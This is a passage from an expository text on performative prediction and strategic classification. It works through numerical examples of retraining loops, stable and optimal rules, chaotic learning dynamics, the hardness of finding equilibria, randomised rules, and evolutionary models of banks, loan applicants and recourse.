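The loss is about 0.179 at the stable rule. Its lowest value, 0.170, is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. Under that optimal rule, the forecaster predicts heads with 90% confidence, but only 80% of the coins land heads. This exaggeration adds 0.01 to the loss, but the coins are also more lopsided than under the stable rule, which reduces the loss due to chance from 0.179 to 0.16.

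Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways to lower the loss "learning" and "steering". A forecaster learns by fitting the coins as they are and steers by making them easier to predict. Retraining involves no deliberate steering. If the forecaster tested a weight of 0.4 on coins tossed under the stable rule, its loss would be 0.197, and there would seem to be no reason to adopt that weight, because the benefit appears only after the coins respond. When the forecaster predicts people instead of coins, steering means changing their behaviour or circumstances to make the predictions more accurate.

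Perdomo and colleagues also proved a limit on how far apart the two kinds of rule can be:

distance between optimal and stable rule ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most the loss itself can change when a record changes by one unit. For the coin, if the forecaster keeps all predictions between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the bound is 0.25, while the actual distance is 0.133. An authority whose population hardly responds can therefore treat a stable rule as a good substitute for the optimal one.

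When people respond more strongly, the stable rule can be much worse, even though retraining still converges. Suppose that when the bank whose higher interest rates cause more defaults predicts a default share of θ, the share who default is 0.1 + 0.7θ. If the bank starts by predicting no defaults, 10% of its borrowers default, then 17%, then 21.9%. Because ρ is 0.7, the loop settles, with a third of borrowers defaulting every year and a loss of 0.222. If the bank had kept predicting no defaults, only 10% would have defaulted and its loss would have been 0.1, the lowest it could achieve. A bank that retrains doesn't keep that forecast, because it is wrong every year.

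The bank cannot always find the better rule by making small changes and keeping those that help. Its performative risk, 0.1 + 0.5θ − 0.4θ², forms a hill that peaks at θ = 0.625. A bank that starts with θ above that value would move by small steps toward predicting that everyone defaults, where the loss is 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such hills can occur even when ρ is below 1, so convergence to a stable rule does not show that the optimal rule is easy to find.

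### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender to see how retraining behaves with a more realistic rule. They took the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring data set, 45% of whom had defaulted, and scaled every feature to the same spread. The lender predicted default from ten features with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. They added a penalty to give the loss enough curvature.

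Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. The effort a change required grew with the square of its size, as in the model of the hidden sheep, so each applicant shifted each of the three features by ε times that feature's weight, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. A larger ε meant that changes took less effort. The shifts had no effect on who defaulted, so they were all gaming.

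Retraining settled within a few rounds for small ε but did not settle for large ε. The researchers then repeated the simulation with only two features to plot the path of the rule. The path ended close to the optimal rule for small ε, while the rule swung back and forth for large ε.

The theorem's condition turned out to be stricter than necessary, since retraining can converge even when ρ is above 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. Of the values of ε that the researchers tried, only the smallest, 0.01, met the condition. They also tested a gentler form of retraining, in which the lender takes one small step toward a better fit in each round. None of their values met the corresponding condition for that method, yet it too converged when ε was small. This is expected, because the proof covers the worst combination of data and response, and an actual population may be easier to deal with.

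The simulation assumed how borrowers respond, so it cannot show where real borrowers would fall on this scale. Hardt argues that the influence of real systems is often large, and Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions "patently false in practice" for decisions with a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports that in Wisconsin, pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold were much more likely to graduate than those above it, because schools give extra help to pupils below the threshold. A tiny change in the rule can move a pupil across the threshold and abruptly change that pupil's chance of graduating, so no finite ε describes the response.

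That objection is strongest for individual pupils. In a large and varied population, a tiny change in the rule usually moves only a few people across the cutoff, and the total shift may be gradual. But the shift can still be large, and if many people have nearly the same score, they may all cross at once.

### What the economists of 1954 proved

The idea of a stable rule comes from the correct public forecast, which economists studied in the 1950s. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished a private forecast, which nobody else sees, from a public one, which can change the outcome. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes Grunberg and Modigliani's main model, a market for a commodity. Suppliers act partly on the price they expect, and a published forecast P affects that expectation, so the resulting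 price is a function of the forecast, R(P). The forecast is correct when P equals R(P), which is where the line in Simon's graph meets the diagonal. Simon had election forecasts in mind, which can draw voters toward the predicted winner or the underdog.

The 1954 argument assumes much less than the theorem about retraining. It works however steeply people respond, as long as the response has no jumps, so it covers even the tax office whose inspections swung ever more widely. But it proves only that a correct forecast exists. There may be several, and the argument includes no procedure for reaching any of them.

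Palacio-Vera's main objection is that an economist can't calculate the correct forecast without knowing the whole function R, including how far suppliers believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Retraining avoids this problem when people respond weakly. The tax office doesn't need to know the formula 1 − 0.5θ or anything about taxpayers' beliefs, because it can publish a rate, count the false returns and repeat. But the population must respond in the same way every year. A forecaster who gets only one chance, as with a single election, cannot use this method.

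The existence result does not always extend to markets with uncertainty. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in these markets, even when the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

In the economists' original model, the outcome followed exactly from the forecast, so a correct forecast had no error and no other forecast could be more accurate. Performative prediction allows for chance and for rules too simple to fit everyone, so even the best available rule for a given set of data has some loss. Another rule may produce data that are easier to predict.

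Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a procedure for making accurate forecasts when the forecasts affect outcomes but not people's features. It works for any response, even one with jumps, if the forecaster may choose some predictions at random, and in many cases it is no harder than ordinary machine learning. But Perdomo also proved that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose, for example, that whatever chance a forecaster announces becomes the true chance. Announcements of 0%, 50% and 100% are then all exactly right, but the expected squared loss is 0.25 at 50%, the highest for any announcement, and zero at 0% and 100%. A forecaster who started at 50% and retrained on the results would stay there.

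## When retraining alternates, turns chaotic or has no equilibrium to find

Retraining always settles when ρ is below 1. Above 1 it may not, and a tax office can keep missing a stable rule even when one exists. Suppose, as before, that everyone cheats when there are no inspections, but each 10 percentage points of inspection now removes 15 points of cheating. The share of false returns is then 1 − 1.5θ until θ reaches two thirds, and zero above that, so ρ is 1.5. An office that inspects 40% of returns finds 40% of them false and has no reason to change. But an office that starts with no inspections receives only false returns, so it inspects them all the next year. It then finds none false and stops inspecting, and the cycle repeats.

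### Alternation with and without a stable rule

The office ends up alternating even if it starts closer to 40%, because its distance from 40% grows by half each year. If it starts at 41%, it inspects nobody after eleven retrainings, then alternates between everybody and nobody.

While it alternates, the office is wrong about every return every year. Its loss is 1, the highest possible, compared with 0.24 at the stable rate. On average it inspects half of all returns, and half of all returns are false. If it had inspected half of them every year, only 25% would have been false. The alternating office wastes many of its inspections, because inspecting more than two thirds of returns deters nobody else.

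Smaller steps prevent this, as they did for the overshooting office in the first section. If the office moves a fraction a of the way towards each year's figure, its distance from 40% is multiplied by 1 − 2.5a each year (a negative multiplier means it lands on the other side). The swings die out when a is below 0.8. If a is 0.4, an office that starts with no inspections reaches 40% in one step.

The threshold population from the first section, where everybody cheats if the office inspects less than half the returns and nobody cheats otherwise, could produce the same record of inspections (none, all, none, all), but it has no stable rule. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable rule must exist if ε is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the authority chooses from a bounded range of rules. With an ordinary loss such as squared error, a stable rule can therefore be missing only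 if the response has a jump or something close to one.

An office can tell the two populations apart by taking smaller steps. If it moves a tenth of the way each year, it settles at 40% in the first population but ends up moving between 45% and 55% indefinitely in the one with the threshold. Even smaller steps narrow the band, but everybody still cheats in some years and nobody does in others.

### A thousand rounds of simulated retraining

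An authority with several weights to set can alternate in the same way. Björkegren and colleagues tested what they call the "industry approach", in which a company keeps its rule secret and refits it from time to time. Their simulation was more favorable to this approach than practice would be, because people always responded exactly as the model predicted and nothing else changed.

The simulated policymaker pays each person an amount that it predicts from three behaviours. The first behaviour is by far the best predictor, with a true weight of 3 against 0.1 for each of the others, but it is also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression on data from before people respond to the payments gives it a weight of 3.04. Once payments follow that regression, the people who find the behaviour easiest to change, who also naturally do more of it, raise it by about 31 units, though it naturally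 varies by only about 1 unit. This causes the jump in squared error, from 0.27 to almost 4,000, mentioned in the section on how people respond.

The policymaker then retrains on the last round alone or on all rounds so far. The table shows the weight on the first behaviour and the loss once people have responded.

| Retrainings so far | Last round only: weight | Last round only: loss | All past rounds: weight | All past rounds: loss |
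|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.04 | 3,961 | 3.04 | 3,961 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 626 | 0.06 | 626 |
| 2 | 3.11 | 4,332 | 0.17 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 619 | 0.17 | 4.4 |
| 100 | | | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.74 | 11,612 | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| 1,001 | 0.70 | 565 | | |

If the policymaker retrains on only the last round's data, the rule never settles. When the first behaviour has a high weight, people inflate it so much that it looks almost useless as a predictor, and the next regression moves the weight to the other two behaviours. People then distort those and mostly leave the first alone, so it looks like a good predictor again. After a thousand retrainings the rule still alternates, and the worse of its two versions has become nearly three times as bad as the original regression.

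Using all past data works better because each new round is a smaller part of the total, so it moves the rule less. The same change would help the tax office whose stable rate is 40%. If it sets its inspection rate to the average share of false returns in all previous years, it inspects 0%, 100%, 50%, 41.7% and 40.6% of returns in its first five years.

Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their policymaker would have to announce more than a thousand different rules to approach equilibrium. The weights do take that long, but most of the reduction in loss comes much sooner. After a hundred retrainings, the loss is within 9% of 1.94, the loss under a rule they designed to allow for gaming from the start. If each round lasted a year, though, people would still receive badly wrong payments for the first two years. A long memory also helps only while people keep responding in the same way, because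 old records mislead an authority once the population has changed for other reasons.

### Chaos

An authority can at least recognise a regular alternation and predict the next turn. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that the loop can also become chaotic. In their model, several predictors forecast the same outcome, as when hedge funds forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. The outcome is

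y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ)·x + noise

Here x is a list of features and θ⁰ holds the weights that link them to the outcome when nobody makes predictions. Predictor i uses the weights θⁱ, and λᵢ measures its influence (for a hedge fund, its capital). The minus signs make predictions self-defeating, as in the tax example. The more heavily the predictors rely on a feature, the more they push the outcome the other way. Each predictor's weights must be zero or more and add up to 1.

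The predictors do not refit their rules from scratch. In each round, a predictor works out how its loss on the current data would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then raises the weights that would reduce the loss and lowers the others. The learning rate, η (eta), sets how far it moves. With two features, and all predictors starting from the same weights, a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole system. Its next value is

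p / (p + (1 − p)e^(u(p − v)))

where v is the stable weight. If p is above v, the exponential is greater than 1 and p falls. If p is below v, it rises. The strength of the correction, u, is proportional to η(1 + L), where L is the total influence of all the predictors. Greater influence therefore has the same effect on u as a higher learning rate.

Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some technical conditions, predictors with any fixed amount of influence converge to the stable rule if their learning rates are small enough. In this model the stable rule is also optimal. They also proved that the system becomes chaotic at any fixed learning rate, however small, once the predictors' total influence is large enough. So if each new predictor adds the same influence, a market of predictors with a small, fixed learning rate will eventually become chaotic as more of them join.

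In their simulation, v is 0.7 and u is 20η(1 + L). Each round multiplies a small departure from v by 1 − u·v(1 − v), so the departure dies out only if u is below about 9.5. If the learning rate η is 0.05 and every predictor has an influence of 1, the system returns to 0.7 after a small disturbance with eight predictors (u = 9) but not with nine (u = 10).

The chaotic case in the simulation has the same learning rate and an influence of 14, so u is 15. Starting from 0.20, p moves to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, without settling into a pattern. The paths from 0.20 and 0.21 stay within 0.05 of each other for six rounds, but their values are 0.59 and 0.45 in the ninth round and 0.30 and 0.52 in the nineteenth. Although the calculation involves no randomness, an authority in this position could not forecast its own rule far ahead unless it knew its current weights and the population's response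 with extreme precision.

The theorem uses a definition of chaos from a 1975 paper by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system is Li-Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points (too many to list, like the points on a line) such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together, but also keep moving apart by a distance that does not shrink to zero. Piliouras and Yu showed that with enough influence, some starting weights repeat every three rounds. Li and Yorke had proved that in a system described by one number, such a cycle implies chaos in this sense, as well as cycles of every other length.

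A system can meet this definition of chaos even if chaotic starting points are so rare that an authority would almost never start from one. From nearly everywhere else, the rule might settle into an ordinary cycle. The simulation is therefore important evidence, because it shows irregular behaviour without a carefully chosen starting point. The irregularity also persisted when the predictor estimated its corrections from small samples.

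The result also covers a single authority, because only the total influence matters. The simulation had only one predictor. But the model leaves out gaming, since people's features stay fixed and only the outcomes respond.

Strong influence is less of a problem when outcomes move towards the predictions than when they move against them, as cheating does in the tax office example. Hardt studied populations in which outcomes follow the predictions equally strongly in every direction. Each time the authority retrains, the part of the data that does not respond to predictions pulls the rule the same way. If the authority also controls the overall size of the rule's weights, that pull eventually determines their relative sizes, however strong the feedback and however small the unresponsive part.

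### How hard a stable rule can be to find

If retraining fails, the authority might look for a stable rule another way. This is easy when it has only one number to set. The office whose stable rate is 40% could inspect 50% of returns, find 25% false and conclude that its rate was too high. It could then try 25%, find 62.5% false and conclude that this rate was too low. If it keeps halving the range, its fifth trial will be at 40.6%. This search doesn't work with hundreds of weights, because whether one weight is too high depends on all the others.

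Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding an approximately stable rule is "PPAD-complete" even when ρ is only just above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and finding it is like following a path to its end. The path has a beginning, never branches and never returns to an earlier point, so it must end somewhere, but it can be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game is also PPAD-complete.

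The proof hides a hard problem inside a population. Take any continuous function T that turns one list of weights into another, and suppose that under the rule θ the population's average record is

(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

With squared loss, retraining returns exactly this average. A rule is therefore stable only if T(θ) = θ, and finding such a θ can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If λ is small, the data nearly match the rule, and ρ exceeds 1 by at most λ times the sensitivity of T. So finding a stable rule can be this hard even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

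The authority has to find the stable rule more precisely when λ is small, because an error in the rule becomes 1/λ times as large in the hidden problem. The hardness therefore depends on the accuracy the authority wants as well as on ρ. If it accepts an error of 0.001, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07, and for an error of 0.0001, they exist with ρ no higher than about 1.007. For a fixed accuracy, Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient method that works when ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller amount, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt.

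They leave open whether these results apply to the basic game of strategic classification, where the cost to people of changing their data is fixed, and suspect that this case may be easier. But they proved that finding a stable rule is hard when the authority also sets the costs of gaming, for example through audits, which is closer to what a tax office does. Finding an optimal rule instead is also hard. In strategic classification, it is hard even to find a classifier that the authority could not improve by changing its decision about one type of applicant.

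### Mixtures of rules

The hardness results assume that the authority must settle on one rule. Farina and Perdomo let it choose at random among several. Such a mixture is stable if no single rule has a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. An authority using a stable mixture would find no reason in its records to prefer a single rule.

To find one, the authority can use any no-regret learning method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Its regret after T rounds is

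total loss of the rules it used − total loss of the best single rule on the same data

If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round tends to zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that if the authority picks at random, with equal chances, from all the rules it has used, the mixture is stable up to an error equal to the average regret.

The proof is short because the bounds for no-regret methods already hold for any sequence of data, including data from an opponent who sees each rule before choosing how to respond. A population that adapts to the rule is no harder to handle than such an opponent. The result therefore holds without a limit on ε, and it covers discontinuous responses and the straight-line loss that made retraining jump between extremes in the previous section.

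Retraining on the last round alone is not a no-regret method. In the threshold example, it has a loss of 1 every year, while a constant prediction of 50% would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same returns, so the regret stays at 0.75 a year.

Retraining on all past data does qualify when the loss is curved, as squared loss is here. Starting from zero, the office in the threshold example inspects these shares of returns:

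0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …

The authority alternates each year between inspecting exactly half of the returns, when nobody cheats, and slightly less than half, when everybody does. As the lower rate approaches one half, the loss approaches 1/4 in both kinds of year. About half of all the returns are false, so the best constant prediction would have been 50%, also with a loss of 1/4. No fixed rule beats the mixture by more than a small and shrinking amount.

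But it never reaches zero. Any mixture for this population has a loss of at least 1/4, and some fixed rule always does slightly better on the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo prove in general that an exactly stable mixture may not exist, although the authority can get as close as it likes. They also show that for some non-convex losses, the authority cannot get arbitrarily close. In their example, the loss falls as the prediction gets further from the outcome, but the outcome always changes to match the prediction. Large neural networks also have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to an authority that uses one.

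Averaging the rules in a mixture can produce a single stable rule when ρ is at most 1, but may not when ρ is larger. In the threshold example, a mixture that inspects 49% of returns in half the years and 50% in the others is nearly stable. But inspecting the average, 49.5%, every year is far from stable, because everybody cheats at that rate.

The guarantee also holds when several authorities predict at once, regardless of how many there are or how strongly they influence the data. This does not contradict the chaos result, which assumes a fixed learning rate, because no-regret methods typically take smaller and smaller steps. In the chaotic simulation, the weight on the first feature averages 0.7 over time, the stable value, but a predictor that stayed at 0.7 would have had a lower loss on the same data.

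A similar result holds for populations that remember earlier rules, whose behaviour may therefore go through its own cycles. In that case the guarantee covers only the sequence of rules the authority actually used, which on average does about as well as any fixed rule would have done on the same data.

None of these results shows that the rule in force stops changing. Only the mixture as a whole is stable, so an authority that wants the guarantee has to keep drawing rules at random, and two identical people may get different decisions. Björkegren and colleagues object that randomising makes a rule harder to game but undermines a main purpose of transparency, letting people know how the authority will judge them. Farina and Perdomo assume that people respond to the particular rule the authority has drawn. That makes sense for their example of schools, where pupils either receive help or don't,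 but taxpayers who file before they know which rate applies can respond only to what they expect.

Stability is also not a measure of welfare, because the comparison with a fixed rule takes people's behaviour as given. In the threshold example, an office that committed to inspecting half the returns every year would have the same loss as the office that keeps learning, 1/4, and would carry out about as many inspections. But nobody would cheat, whereas under the learning office everybody cheats every second year.

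## Cycles between strict and lenient institutions

The alternating tax office revised its inspection rate once a year, and taxpayers all responded to the new rate at once. The loop can also cycle when both sides change gradually, by copying whatever has worked for others. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models this with a population of banks and a population of loan applicants.

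### Banks and applicants

Half of the applicants are qualified, meaning they would repay a loan. A qualified person can apply without preparation or adapt, which means paying to raise their score further. An unqualified person can fake a better score or improve, and those who improve would repay. A bank is lenient if it sets a medium threshold and strict if it sets a high one. The table shows whom each kind of bank accepts.

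| Applicant | Lenient bank | Strict bank |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, does nothing | accepts | rejects |
| Qualified, adapts | accepts | accepts |
| Unqualified, fakes | accepts, unless it can detect faking | rejects |
| Unqualified, improves | accepts | rejects, unless it offers recourse |

A bank earns 10 from a borrower who repays, loses 50 on one who doesn't, and earns nothing when it rejects someone. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant. Faking costs 1, while adapting and improving each cost 5. These numbers are illustrative and aren't based on lending data.

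The shares of banks and applicants that use each strategy change according to replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average in its population and shrinks if it earns less. When a population has two strategies and a share x uses the first, x changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (earnings of the first − earnings of the second)

Hiding sheep spread along the same S-shaped curve as households copied their neighbours, but the speed did not depend on how much they gained by it. Suppose every population starts evenly split. A lenient bank then loses 5 per applicant on average, because a quarter of its applicants are fakers. A strict bank earns 2.5, so lenient banks start to become strict. Nobody in the model needs to know the rule or work out a best response.

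### Three versions of the model

In the first version, lenient banks cannot detect faking and strict banks offer no recourse. People always do better by faking than by improving, because every bank treats the two alike and faking costs 4 less. As faking spreads, lenient banks lose money and become strict. Once more than 10% of banks are strict, qualified people are better off adapting.

Couto and colleagues ran this version from 8,000 starting points, spaced evenly over all possible mixes. Every run ended with all banks strict, all qualified people adapting and all unqualified people faking. The banks then accept every qualified applicant and reject every unqualified one. But qualified people lose 5 to prove they are qualified, a loss that other researchers call social burden, and unqualified people have no reason to improve.

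In the second version, lenient banks detect all faking. They now earn at least as much as strict banks whatever applicants do, and improving beats faking once more than 8% of banks are lenient. From 96% of starting points, the model ends with all banks lenient, qualified people doing nothing extra and unqualified people improving.

The other 4% probably start with very few lenient banks. If all qualified people adapt and all unqualified people fake, both kinds of bank lend to exactly the same applicants, so strict banks have no reason to copy lenient ones. If fewer than 8% of banks are lenient at that point, improving isn't worthwhile either. Better detection may come too late if nearly all banks are already strict. Couto and colleagues consider perfect detection a very strong assumption.

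The third version drops that assumption and adds algorithmic recourse, which means telling rejected people what they would have to change to qualify. Strict banks now accept anyone who really improves, so an unqualified person who improves can get a loan from any bank, for a net gain of 45. A faker can get one only from a lenient bank, so faking brings a larger average gain than improving only when more than 92% of banks are lenient.

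Starting from an even split, the system settles with all qualified people adapting, all unqualified people improving, and about 65% of banks strict. Every bank then accepts every applicant, so strict and lenient banks earn the same and their shares stop changing. Most starting points lead to a similar outcome, though the share of strict banks varies. With recourse, all unqualified people improve even without perfect detection, but qualified people still bear the burden of adapting.

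### One cycle

Some starting points with many lenient banks and few fakers lead to a cycle instead. One example starts with 85% of banks being lenient, half of the qualified people adapting, and 10% of the unqualified people faking. The qualified people soon stop adapting, and only the banks and the unqualified people keep changing.

The centre of the cycle is the mix at which neither group would gain by switching. Banks are indifferent when the profit that strict banks miss by rejecting qualified people equals the loss that lenient banks make on fakers. Per applicant, the missed profit is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the loss is 0.5 × 50 = 25 times the share of unqualified people who fake, so the two are equal when that share is 20%. Unqualified people are indifferent when 92% of banks are lenient. In symbols, the centre is at

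lenient share = (b + c_F − c_I)/b = (50 + 1 − 5)/50 = 92%

faking share = ρp/(λ(1 − p)) = (10 × 0.5)/(50 × 0.5) = 20%

where b is the value of a loan to the applicant, c_F and c_I are the costs of faking and improving, ρ and λ are the bank's gain and loss, and p is the share of applicants who are qualified.

The model has many possible cycles around this centre, some wider than others. One of them runs as follows:

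1. When 92% of banks are lenient and only 12% of unqualified people fake, lenient banks earn more than strict ones. Their share rises to 96%, which makes faking pay, and faking spreads to 20%.
2. Strict banks now earn more. The lenient share falls back to 92%, but faking still pays until then and reaches 30%.
3. With fewer than 92% of banks lenient, improving pays better than faking. Faking falls to 20%, while the lenient share drops to 87%.
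4. Lenient banks earn more again. Their share climbs back to 92% as faking falls to 12%, and the cycle starts over.

For part of each cycle, fewer than 90% of banks are lenient, and a qualified person would do better to adapt. But an average of 92% are lenient over the whole cycle, so adapting does worse in the long run and doesn't spread.

Cycles occur only if the share of qualified applicants is below λ/(λ + ρ), which is five sixths with these payoffs. Above that level, lenient banks earn more than strict ones even if every unqualified person fakes. If 85% are qualified, for example, a lenient bank gains 8.5 per applicant from qualified people and loses 7.5 on fakers, while a strict bank earns nothing because qualified people have stopped adapting. Banks then have no reason to become strict again, and the model can settle with all banks lenient and all unqualified people faking. This can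 also happen without recourse if enough applicants are qualified.

Couto and colleagues regard the cycles as better than the steady outcome with recourse because qualified people no longer have to adapt, but the payoffs only partly support this view. Over a cycle, qualified people gain 46 on average instead of 45, and unqualified people gain 45 either way. Banks earn only 4 per applicant instead of 10, because lenient banks lend to fakers and strict banks turn away qualified people. That is less than the 5 they earn in the first version, where all banks are strict.

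### Faster retraining

The model includes a parameter for how quickly banks change their strategies compared with applicants, which Couto and colleagues interpret as the speed of retraining. This parameter does not affect which outcomes are stable, but it can affect which stable outcome the model reaches.

In one test, 85% of applicants are qualified and banks gain 20 from each good loan. Without recourse or reliable detection, the two stable outcomes are that all banks are strict and qualified people adapt, or that all banks are lenient and qualified people do nothing. Unqualified people fake in both. When banks and applicants change at the same speed, 30% of starting points lead to the lenient outcome. When banks change five times as fast as applicants, 52% do. Banks earn 9.5 per applicant in the lenient outcome and 17 in the strict one, so faster retraining makes them more likely to end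 up where they earn less. Higher profits on good loans have a similar effect, since only 15% of starting points lead to the lenient outcome when the gain is 10 instead of 20.

The payoffs suggest why changing quickly can hurt the banks. Once all unqualified people fake, lenient banks earn more than strict ones only if more than 44% of qualified people are not adapting. If banks change slowly, qualified people have time to adapt, and the advantage of being lenient disappears. If banks change quickly, they may all become lenient before enough qualified people adapt, and then nobody needs to.

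Faster retraining has a similar effect in the version with recourse. If only half the applicants are qualified, it also causes more starting points to lead to cycles, but doesn't change the average amount of faking over a cycle.

### Recourse when places are limited

Recourse works for everyone who follows it in this model because banks never run out of loans, but many public programmes have a fixed number of places. Suppose 100 people apply for 30 places, and the 30 successful applicants all score above 60 points. If 40 of the others follow advice to raise their scores to exactly 60, the same 30 people still get the places, and the advice helps none of the 40.

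In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) proposes a method for deciding whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, given that the cut-off will move as people follow the advice. In simulations with four real and two artificial data sets, people were more likely to be accepted when the advice anticipated this change than when it used the old cut-off. Setting a separate target for each person could achieve the highest success rates, but required more effort from the people advised. Because the number of places is fixed, even with perfect advice, each person who succeeds by following it displaces someone else.

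Advice can also fail when places are not scarce, because people who follow it change the data on which the authority retrains its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives the example of job applicants who use tools to increase their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If many do so, activity there will no longer indicate programming ability, and a retrained model will stop rewarding it. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) proposes advice that stays valid for a set period, so that people have time to act on it before they reapply.

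### A single institution whose users want accuracy

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) also uses evolutionary game theory, but it studies a single institution whose users all benefit from accurate predictions. A group of users grows if it gets more accurate predictions than average, perhaps because satisfied users invite their friends, and shrinks if it gets less accurate ones. The institution then retrains its model on the new mix of users.

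If the institution always finds the most accurate classifier available, every stable outcome has only one group left. With two groups, the accuracy of any fixed classifier plotted against the mix of users is a straight line. The best achievable accuracy at each mix is the highest of these lines, so it forms a curve that sags in the middle and peaks at the ends. As the better-served group grows, the best achievable accuracy always rises along this curve, until the other group disappears.

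A population whose shared measure of success always rises cannot return to an earlier mix, so this loop does not cycle. The lending model has no such measure, because fakers gain from the banks' mistakes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, draws the same distinction for a different learning rule, which settles in a game where players' interests are aligned and cycles in one where they conflict.

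Saig and Rosenfeld also show that groups can coexist when the classifier is imperfect, as it would be in practice. Even with an optimal classifier, the institution can keep both groups by training as if the group above its target share were below it. If the target is an even split and one group has grown to 60%, the institution weights the data as if that group made up 40%. Saig and Rosenfeld tested this in a simulation where the two groups were photographs and their mirror images. Accuracy was 93.5% with a mix of both and 92.6% with either group alone, but the mix survived only with the reweighting.

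All this assumes that people leave a service that predicts them badly. Taxpayers can't easily leave a tax office, though people who qualify for a benefit may stop applying for it.

### From competing banks to one state

A state usually has no competitors to copy, so the banks in the lending model must be reinterpreted before the model's results can apply to government. In one respect, the banks are more like a state than they seem, because applicants meet them at random and cannot seek out a lenient one. The banks compete only by copying whichever strategy earns more.

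The banks could represent local offices or officials within one state, who copy the practices of more successful colleagues. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) studies a model of this kind, in which citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to inspect. Inspecting has a cost, and catching a criminal brings a reward. In very large populations, crime and inspection rates cycle indefinitely. The average crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, so if the cost is a quarter of the reward, the average is 25% however severe the penalty.

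In smaller populations, the cycles eventually end because a strategy disappears by chance, leaving nobody to copy it from. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime usually died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. With very few inspectors, a low initial crime rate could lead every citizen to turn to crime, because the inspectors found too little crime to make inspection worthwhile and all stopped. A real government would not be stuck there, since it could order inspections to resume. *Understanding Recurrent Crime as System-Immanent Collective Behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) describes an earlier model in which people interact with their neighbours. Cycles also appear in that model, but only for some levels of temptation and inspection cost.

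Alternatively, a single state could choose at random between the lenient and strict rules for each case, and gradually shift towards whichever works better. The share of lenient banks then becomes the probability that a case gets the lenient rule. Garrido-Merchán describes a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that supports this interpretation. It concerns a learner who makes an action more likely each time it brings a reward, in proportion to the reward. If the adjustments are very small, the learner's probabilities follow the replicator equations over any fixed period.

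A state that revises its policy once a year may make large adjustments, which would make the cycles grow. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, explain that when learning of this kind happens in separate steps, the players drift away from the centre towards the extremes. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two learners play rock-paper-scissors, starting with a nearly equal chance of each move. Over 2,000 steps, a measure of their distance from equal chances grows from 0.036 to 1.2.

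Many states would instead apply one threshold to everybody, which rules out a mix of 92% lenient and 8% strict. With the payoffs of the lending model and recourse, such a state would probably settle on the strict rule. All qualified people would then adapt and all unqualified people would improve, so the state would see no gain in its records from being lenient. If it tried the lenient rule, unqualified people would start faking, and the state would lose 20 per applicant until it became strict again. The burden of keeping the strict rule stable would fall on qualified people, who would have to keep adapting.

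A state that could commit to a random mix of the strict and lenient rules could avoid most of that loss. If it applied the lenient rule to exactly 91% of cases, qualified people would do slightly better by not adapting, and unqualified people would do slightly better by improving than by faking. The state would earn 9.55 per applicant, nearly as much as under the strict rule. But the mix would not last through retraining, because the lenient rule would look better with no fakers in the data. The tax office's commitment to inspect half of all returns would fail for the same reason.

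The payoffs might also be different for a state. In the model, a bank that rejects a qualified person loses only the profit it would have made, but a welfare office that refuses an eligible family has failed at its task. If each wrongful refusal counted as a loss of 10, the share of unqualified people faking at the centre of the cycle would rise from 20% to 40%, because the authority would tolerate more faking before it became strict.

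## Which side adapts faster, and who leads as a result

Unlike a tax office that publishes a binding inspection rate, most authorities do not commit to a rule in advance, and both sides keep changing what they do. In the lending model, faster retraining affected only which stable outcome the banks and applicants reached. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that speed can also determine who leads. The slower side leads because each of its choices stays in place long enough for the faster side to respond.

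### Epochs and the spam filter

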